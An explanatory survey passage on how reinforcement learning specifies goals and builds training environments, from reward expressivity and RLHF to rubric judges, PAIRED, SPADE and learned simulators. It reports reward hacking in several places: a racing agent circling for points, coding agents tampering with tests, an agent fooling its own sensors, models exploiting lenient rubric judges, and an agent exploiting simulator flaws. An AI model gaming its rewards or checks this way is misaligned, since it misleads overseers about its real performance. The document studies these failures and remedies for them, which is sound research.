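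It is also unclear how new the private games were to the models. The foundation had warned in its launch report that developers could train on large numbers of imitation games, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of Astra or its rivals. But the offline contest suggests that success doesn't depend on the largest companies' models. Its winner scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, used an openly available model on one graphics processor, with no training on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

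The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. For ARC-AGI-3, its designers fixed much of each task in advance. Every game has a few controls, a world that changes only when the player acts, and a solution that some people can find within about 20 minutes. The agent is not told the goal, but a programmer has coded it into the game, and the level ends when the agent reaches it. A robot can explore a stranger's kitchen in the same way, but no built-in test detects when the kitchen is tidy enough for its owner.

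## Learning the goal from people, 2016 to 2026

Reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that even a goal such as a tidy kitchen can be turned into a score. Richard Sutton called this assumption the reward hypothesis, the claim that anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. It implies that every goal has a suitable reward function, although somebody still has to find it. If the hypothesis is false, this kind of training cannot achieve some goals, however carefully the designer works.

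### Goals that no reward function can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They treated a task as, for example, a set of acceptable policies. They proved that for some tasks, no reward function gives all the acceptable policies the top score and every other policy a lower one.

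One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that lays one plate at each of two places at a table. The plates can be red or blue, but they must not match. The robot's state includes which place it is at, but not the color of the other plate. Let the reward at the first place be a for red and b for blue, and at the second place c for red and d for blue. The two acceptable tables earn a + d and b + c, and the two matching tables earn a + c and b + d. But

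(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d)

If each acceptable table earns 10, the two matching tables also earn 20 in total, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers makes both acceptable tables earn more than both matching ones.

Adding the color of the first plate to the state solves this problem. The same remedy works for another of their examples, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. However, Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that suits them all. This is a more serious problem for a robot that will work in thousands of homes, because its designer does not know which home it will be in.

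Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They described a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
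2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
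5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that experience.

The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new. The plates violate the fifth because blue is the better second plate after red and red is better after blue, and a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference.

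Some sensible goals violate the other conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the shortest average journey with an average risk below 2 on some scale. Route A takes 30 minutes with a risk of 1, and route B takes 20 minutes with a risk of 3, so the company must choose A. Then it moves half of its trips to a route that takes 40 minutes with a risk of 0. If the other half use A, the average journey takes 35 minutes with a risk of 0.5. If they use B, it takes 30 minutes with a risk of 1.5, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers B, a reversal that the independence condition rules out.

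Bowling and colleagues say such cases fall outside their definition of a rational goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues instead that researchers should notice which goals they exclude when they choose to write a reward. These include goals involving values that nobody can rank against each other, and Bowling and colleagues themselves mention justice and mercy as a possible example. Both sides accept the mathematics and disagree only about how much of what people want it leaves out.

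### A racing boat that did not race

Even when a suitable reward function exists, designers may write a different one. In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course, but they earn points by hitting targets along the way rather than by making progress. OpenAI included the game in a benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. This is reward hacking, and coding agents do something similar when they tamper with the tests that grade them.

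The learning algorithm had worked properly, since circling did earn more points. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points that guide an agent towards a distant goal. Shaping is safe if the points follow a measure of progress, so that the agent loses as many for moving back as it gained for moving forward. A boat that gained 5 points for getting closer to the finish would lose 5 for returning, so a full circle would earn nothing. The targets in the lagoon instead gave points on every lap. This remedy is hard to apply to most housework, which lacks the reliable measure of progress that a racecourse provides.

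OpenAI suggested that agents could imitate people, learn from human ratings, or infer a common-sense goal from many similar games. It also warned that the last approach could be dangerous, because an agent might learn from racing games that it loses only a few points for leaving the road, and then apply this where the stakes are much higher.

### Goals defined over a learned model

An agent can also earn an undeserved reward by interfering with its own senses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. They argued that an agent whose reward depends only on its observations will use the box. For example, a robot that earns points when its camera shows a tidy kitchen could hold a photograph of one in front of the lens.

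*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed defining the goal in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and the utility function then scores the state of the environment according to that model. Hibbard compared this to his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. A robot of this kind gains nothing from the photograph as long as its model includes the fact that it is looking at a photograph.

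He demonstrated the idea with an environment of three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a regular sequence, but the sequence has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step. The agent could overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the breaks and lose track of the third variable, so it leaves its observations alone.

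The designer must state the goal before the agent has learned the model. To get around this, Hibbard proposed supplying descriptions, such as a person's name and photographs, which the agent would match to something in its model. He conceded that a description might match nothing, and that the method cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. His example goal was "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and he assumed that other algorithms would recognise both John Smith and good health. Tidiness would be harder to describe than John Smith, because people disagree about it.

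### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, let the designer write a flawed reward function but had the robot treat it only as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assumed that designers choose rewards that produce good behavior in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

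In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that lava exists and trains the robot where there is none. Any reward value for lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the robot should conclude that her reward function contains no information about lava.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so uncertainty alone won't stop a robot that plans on the average from taking a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, here −10, which makes it go around.

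In simulated worlds where about 5 per cent of the squares were lava, this cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Its labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which rewards Alice might have meant. The cautious robot kept away from anything unfamiliar, so it would have avoided even something good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot should eventually ask the designer in such cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the method so that a designer can write a separate reward for each of several environments and the algorithm combines them.

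### Learning from comparisons

Many people who could not write a reward function for a backflip can recognise a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train neural networks. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment.
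2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or skip the pair.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to increase the reward that the model predicts.

If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards for clips A and B, the model's prediction is

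P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

With totals of 5 and 3, the gap is 2 and the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, as in Elo chess ratings. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the model much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.84.

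They first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than an agent trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm, because people gave it credit for progress towards overtaking a car. The labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

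Further experiments covered behaviors with no existing reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, one agent learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies. The early clips contained nothing like this behavior, so the reward model had never learned how people would judge it.

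The method still used some written instructions. The people who compared the clips had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The researchers also had to change the environments, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

Later work kept the comparisons but changed how they were made and used. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations and assumed that people would always prefer a demonstration to the agent's own attempt, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). The makers of ChatGPT and other chatbots had people compare written answers instead of clips. A later technique, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model makes many of the comparisons by following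 a list of written principles.

A reward model only approximates the true goal. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who used a second, "gold" reward model in place of the true goal. Beyond a certain point, further training to raise the learned model's score lowered the gold model's score. Remedies include combining several reward models, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them.

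### Building houses in Minecraft

Christiano and colleagues could measure most of their results because Atari games have scores. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah and Wild (2021) proposed a contest with four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. The tasks, all set in the video game *Minecraft*, were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in a village.

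The instructions were to build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, without harming the village. It is much harder to write a program that recognises a village's style than one that counts the blocks in a wall. Competitors received the task instructions in plain English and an environment with the usual Gym interface but no reward. They also received 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task, some unsuccessful. An entry could train for four days in total and use up to ten more hours of human feedback.

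People judged the results. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers of the second contest, in 2022, turned these judgments into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering* (2021) describes the entry that won in 2021, which learned to move around by imitating the demonstrations. Its developers labelled images to train a classifier that recognised things such as caves and animals, and they programmed the order of the subtasks by hand. People had stated the goal in a sentence and judged the results at the end, but the winning team still wrote much of the solution themselves, as Newell and Simon had done for the General Problem Solver.

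*BEDD* (2023), a benchmark based on the contests, kept all four tasks because they were still difficult. It added a fifth, obtaining a diamond shovel, in which the agent earns a reward for each material it needs. Because human judging is slow, researchers wanted at least one task they could use to test new ideas quickly.

### Rubrics that a language model marks

Language models can now do the judging, which makes it cheap enough for training on questions with no single right answer. One method uses a rubric, a list of marking criteria for a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Another model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

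total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one of each, and an answer meets every criterion except the important one. Its reward is (1 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark out of ten.

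The second version worked better. Compared with training on marks a judge gave without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of guidance for the judge in a separate experiment on HealthBench.

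| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as human ones, as long as it had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for individual questions.

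The HealthBench gains call for some caution because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers in both training and testing. An agent that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, since its questions have correct answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that combined the two kinds of grading, with exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions, and did better than either method alone.

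### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such rewards can be trusted. They trained a small language model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of both.

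As training went on, the weaker judge's new decisions to give credit were more often wrong. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit. The share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Typically the judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, or treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

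The model's HealthBench score under the weaker judge rose at first, so some of the improvement was real. It peaked at step 200, and by step 450 a quarter of the gain had disappeared, although the judge's marks were still rising.

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When given the medical rubrics, the panel's models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

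The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90.2 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent to correctness and things to avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead someone. But the panel, like the judges, consisted of language models and may share some of their blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once.

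Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known flaw into the reward so that they could observe a model learning to exploit it. They added a bonus to the judge's mark for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier for features that were already common in good answers. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1.

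Developers can also overestimate a judge if they check it on too few cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a judge that matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54. The system being judged learned to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of terms the judge favored.

There are several ways to limit the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside panel. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It stopped rising at about the time the panel's marks peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out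 some criteria at random at every training step, so that the model doesn't train against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Other researchers would rather base rewards on measured outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, than on anyone's opinion of an answer.

All of these methods also need a supply of situations for judging behavior. Gunjal and colleagues could take their questions from existing collections, but robots have no comparable collection of kitchens to practise in.

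## Generated and learned environments, 2017 to 2026

One way to get more practice kitchens is domain randomisation, which repeatedly changes the details of a single simulated kitchen. The designer sets a range for each property that is hard to measure, such as how much a drawer sticks or how long a motor takes to respond. A program draws new values from these ranges for every attempt, and a single policy has to work in all the variants. Nobody needs to know exactly how a customer's drawer behaves, as long as it behaves like one of the variants. Nick Jakobi used a version of the idea for simulated robots in 1997, and it spread after Josh Tobin and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017.

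### A Rubik's cube in a robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained an agent to control a five-fingered robot hand. The agent practised entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the agent only had to carry out the moves. It could turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. It earned 5 points for each completed move and a little for getting closer to the target position, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

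The researchers modelled the cube's 26 pieces but matched their physics only roughly to a real cube, because they wanted only a plausible starting point for the randomisation. They varied sizes, friction, gravity, the delay before an action took effect, the slack in the motors and the noise in the sensors. They also used randomly generated neural networks to add disturbances that stood in for unmodelled physical effects.

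The effect of randomisation was clearest in a separate network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. When the researchers trained it without varying the lighting, materials and camera angles, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges, which had taken months by hand in an earlier project. Their program starts with a single value for each parameter. It regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others at random and measures how well the policy does. It widens the range if average performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if average performance is below a lower one.

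They compared the two methods on an easier task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. An attempt ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand.

| How the ranges were set | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
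| Automatically, with longer training on more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between 2.7 and 13.3, since extra training contributed to the 32.0. The simulated scores did not show this difference. Hand-set ranges had worked better in the earlier project, but those ranges suited one version of the hardware. A policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes when it was new, but only 4.0 when the researchers reran it after modifying the robot.

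The best policy solved the Rubik's cube in 60 per cent of attempts when the scramble needed 15 face turns, and in 20 per cent when it needed 26. Sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

A single policy can make different movements in different variants. The network had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it was adjusting to the particular hand and cube during an attempt. They suggest that with enough variants, a network cannot memorise a solution for each one and has to learn how to adapt. A kitchen robot could adapt in the same way by pulling harder after a drawer sticks once. But people still chose which parameters to vary, and changing friction or gravity cannot introduce events such as a housemate taking the mug away.

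### Chance, the worst case and regret

Instead of specifying ranges, a designer can write an environment's rules and leave some parameters free for an algorithm to set during training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) defines such an environment as an underspecified POMDP, an ordinary POMDP with an added set Θ of free parameters. The dynamics become T(s, a, θ, s′), so the probability of the next state also depends on θ. For a maze, θ could give the positions of the start, the goal and every wall. It can also change from step to step, like gusts of wind pushing a robot.

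Dennis and colleagues point out that this resembles an old problem in decision theory, how to choose when the probabilities are unknown. They compare three rules:

- Uniform chance gives every setting the same probability, as Laplace recommended when there is no reason to prefer one possibility to another. Domain randomisation works this way.
- The worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the setting in which the current agent scores lowest.
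- The regret rule, based on the work of Leonard Savage, selects the setting in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score.

Suppose an algorithm can choose which of two mazes to give an agent, and only one maze can be solved. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and it currently succeeds in one fifth of its attempts at the solvable maze.

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's average score | Regret |
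|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, with a long corridor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Impossible, with a wall all around the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects the impossible maze, because 0 is less than 0.2. Every policy scores 0 there, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. Uniform random selection wastes half of the training on the same maze. The regret rule selects the solvable maze. Once the agent succeeds there 95 per cent of the time, the regret falls to 0.05, and the algorithm can increase it by finding a harder maze.

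Filling a whole grid of squares uniformly at random also scatters the walls and hardly ever produces a corridor, so the agent gets little practice at following one.

The rules can also rank policies. In a case like one that Dennis and colleagues discuss, a cautious policy earns 75 points in each of five mazes, while a bolder one earns 100 in four and nothing in the fifth. Treating the mazes as equally likely favors the bolder policy, which averages 80 points to the cautious one's 75. If 100 points are achievable in every maze, minimizing the greatest regret favors the cautious policy, whose regret never exceeds 25, while the bolder one's reaches 100. Dennis and colleagues proved more generally that minimizing the greatest regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

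The regret rule chooses settings regardless of how common they are. A robot trained this way might practice for weeks on a cupboard arrangement found in no real home, only because a better robot could handle it.

### Estimating regret with a second agent

To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the best achievable score, and nobody knows that for a maze that has only just been generated. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. An "adversary" builds a maze, and both the "protagonist", which is the agent they want to train, and an "antagonist" attempt it several times. Then

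estimated regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of that regret. Both agents score 0 in an impossible maze, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building one. If agents score more for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the simplest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

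During training, PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few walls and gradually became more complicated. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, the protagonists reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained on worst-case mazes and none for agents trained on random ones. In another, called Maze, the protagonists succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other agents never did. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. As soon as a worst-case adversary could push as hard as the robot's own motors, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

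These success rates are still low, and the regret estimate can be too low as well. If both agents fail in a maze that is difficult but solvable, the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building that maze. The proof that PAIRED finds a policy that minimizes the maximum regret also assumes that the three networks reach an equilibrium, which training does not guarantee.

### Worlds that grow with the agent

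POET, from 2019, kept a population of landscapes, each paired with a two-legged walker. The program made slightly altered copies of the landscapes, discarded those that were too easy or too hard, and sometimes moved a walker to another landscape to see whether it did better there. Dennis and colleagues objected that POET wasted a lot of computation on discarded landscapes, and that a person had to set the threshold for discarding them.

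Minqi Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that a trained adversary was unnecessary. Their program generates levels at random, stores those with high estimated regret and has the agent replay them. Later versions also make small changes to the stored levels, so a simple maze can become complicated over many rounds.

In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which the goals varied as well as the landscapes. A generator combined terrain, objects, other players and simple relations, such as being near a sphere or holding a cube, into new games. The agents played about 700,000 different games. In 2023 DeepMind trained an adaptive agent with a larger memory on a bigger version of XLand, which included hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. Given a few attempts at an unfamiliar game, the agent worked out the rules about as quickly as people did. This was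 much stronger evidence of adaptation than success on new Procgen levels, where the rules of the game stay the same. But each XLand game still combined relations that DeepMind's programmers had supplied.

Language models can write code for games outside any predefined list. But almost all possible games are pointless, and a program that rewards only novelty will produce endless trivial variations. OMNI-EPIC (2024) uses one language model to write new environments as code and another to judge whether they are interesting. The second model has learned from human writing roughly what people find interesting, so nobody has to define it, but it does not learn from the agent's progress.

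The measures of difficulty behind much of this work turned out to be less reliable than their names suggested. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues examined the usual estimates of regret and found that they tracked an agent's success rate more closely than its actual regret. Agents were spending much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues got better results with a simpler score:

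p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one that it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one that it always or never solves.

### A language model that designs its own training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, used both ideas to train a designer of environments. A single language model plays two roles. As designer, it writes an environment as a Python program with the "reset" and "step" commands of Gym, including the dynamics, the reward and the success test. It also writes a hint, which may explain the key idea but must not give the answer. As agent, the same model then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it:

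estimated regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist. In one generated puzzle, the hint raised the average score from 0 to 1. If the agent scores low even with the hint, the environment is probably too hard or broken, and if it scores high without the hint, it has nothing left to learn there.

This estimate can also go wrong if a hint reveals something that no amount of skill could uncover, such as an arbitrary password. The regret would then be high even though the agent could learn nothing from the environment. Perhaps for this reason, Liu and colleagues based only 40 per cent of the designer's reward on regret. The other 60 per cent depends on the agent's success rate without the hint, and the designer receives all of it when that rate is between 40 and 60 per cent. SPADE therefore relies more on success rate than on regret, an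 approach that Rutherford and colleagues' results broadly support.

Any environment in Legg and Hutter's universal measure could in principle be a Python program, so SPADE's designer has almost unlimited choice. But when it worked only from its own ideas, its environments varied little, scoring 0.04 on a diversity scale where 1 means that every environment is different. The score was 0.68 when each round began with passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematical and scientific documents. The designer also sees earlier environments with high regret, so that it can build on them. Even so, late in training the agent's success rate was between 20 and 80 per cent in only about a third of the new environments.

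Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on 400 human-built environments with adjustable difficulty. These are the results for their largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training (%) | 400 hand-built environments (%) | SPADE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 61.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 70.4 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
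| Mathematical puzzles (Reasoning-Gym) | 45.0 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The largest gains were on puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games that the designer wrote. The pattern was the same when SPADE generated simulated software tools and user requests. Scores rose by 13.9 points on a benchmark with a very similar structure and by 3.6 on a less similar one. Liu and colleagues had asked the designer for the general kind of task found in these benchmarks, without showing it their questions. The results are good evidence that a model can write useful practice material for a known kind of test, but weaker evidence that it could do so for an unknown one.

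### Simulators that learn the dynamics

SPADE's programs work because their rules are exact, but nobody can write exact rules for how a wet cloth folds over a tap. A learned simulator gets its dynamics from recordings instead. Researchers often call it a world model, but Zhu notes that this term also covers many other things, including video generators and models that choose actions.

The usual training procedure is simple. Researchers record what an agent observed and did, and a neural network learns to predict each observation from the earlier observations and actions. If h is the history so far, a the action and o′ the next observation, the training penalty is

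−log P(o′ | h, a)

which, as with Christiano and colleagues' reward model, is larger for more surprising outcomes. To simulate a longer episode, the network treats its own prediction as the next observation and repeats the process. Many systems first compress each image into a short list of numbers and make their predictions in that form, which is much cheaper than predicting every pixel. Ordinary videos can help too. They show how cloths and taps usually behave, although only recordings that include actions can show the network what the robot's own movements will do.

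An agent can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as it exploits a badly written reward function. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network on recordings of a game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. It survived for nearly the maximum of 2,100 time steps in the simulator but fewer than 200 in the actual game, about as long as an agent that moves at random.

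Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator less predictable, so that a trick that worked once would often fail the next time. Like domain randomisation, this made practice harder than the real task. At the best setting, the agent lasted about 920 steps in the simulator and about 1,090 in the game. Too much randomness made the simulator too difficult to learn from.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user or an agent move around in it at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, so a wall that someone has painted is usually still painted when they look back. Dreamer 4, which followed a month later, learned a simulator of *Minecraft* from recordings of human players. An agent that practised only in this simulator obtained a diamond in the actual game, which takes thousands of actions, in fewer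 than 1 per cent of attempts.

Newer systems combine the simulator with the agent. Zhu's introduction, from October 2026, describes "world-action models", which learn to predict future observations and actions together. The same network can then predict what will happen from a history and an action, or suggest what to do from a history and a goal. Other researchers have combined learned simulators with the work on regret by replaying the most useful episodes that a simulator has generated.

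A learned simulator still doesn't include a test for success. A robot can use one to predict what the kitchen will look like after it moves the aspirin, but not to determine whether the owner wanted the aspirin moved.

### Simulators made of text

An agent that works with websites or software needs a simulator that predicts text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. A language model can act as the simulator, reading the current page and the agent's click and writing what appears next, or it can write a program that does the simulating. A program applies its rules consistently and reliably tracks details such as the contents of a shopping basket, but this works only where the rules are precise enough to code. A language model can also simulate behaviour that is hard to reduce to rules, such as a customer changing their mind.

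A web page can contain thousands of words, and a click may change only a few, so many simulators predict only the change. This is efficient, but Li and colleagues report one comparison in which short descriptions of changes lost accuracy fastest when the agent planned many steps ahead.

The training data range from real to invented. WebWorld collected 1.06 million recordings of real browsing to train a simulator. Simia used a language model to simulate the user, the agent and the environment, and produced more than 90,000 artificial examples from a handful of real ones. Invented data are much cheaper, but a model that invents a booking site's error messages can only draw on what it has already learned about booking sites, which may be wrong.

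In text versions of household chores and science experiments, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time. That sounds nearly perfect. But if errors are independent and one error spoils an episode, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

So nearly two thirds of long episodes would contain a mistake. Some mistakes are harmless, and a simulator can be useful for comparing two possible next steps even if it would be very unreliable at simulating several hours of work.

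### Can an agent do without a model of its world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a policy that encodes an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent different goals can work out that model from its choices, without looking inside it. The theorem limits the idea, suggested by Rodney Brooks's robots, that modelling the environment might be unnecessary because a robot can look at the world instead.

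The goals in the proof are sequences of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. Competence means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

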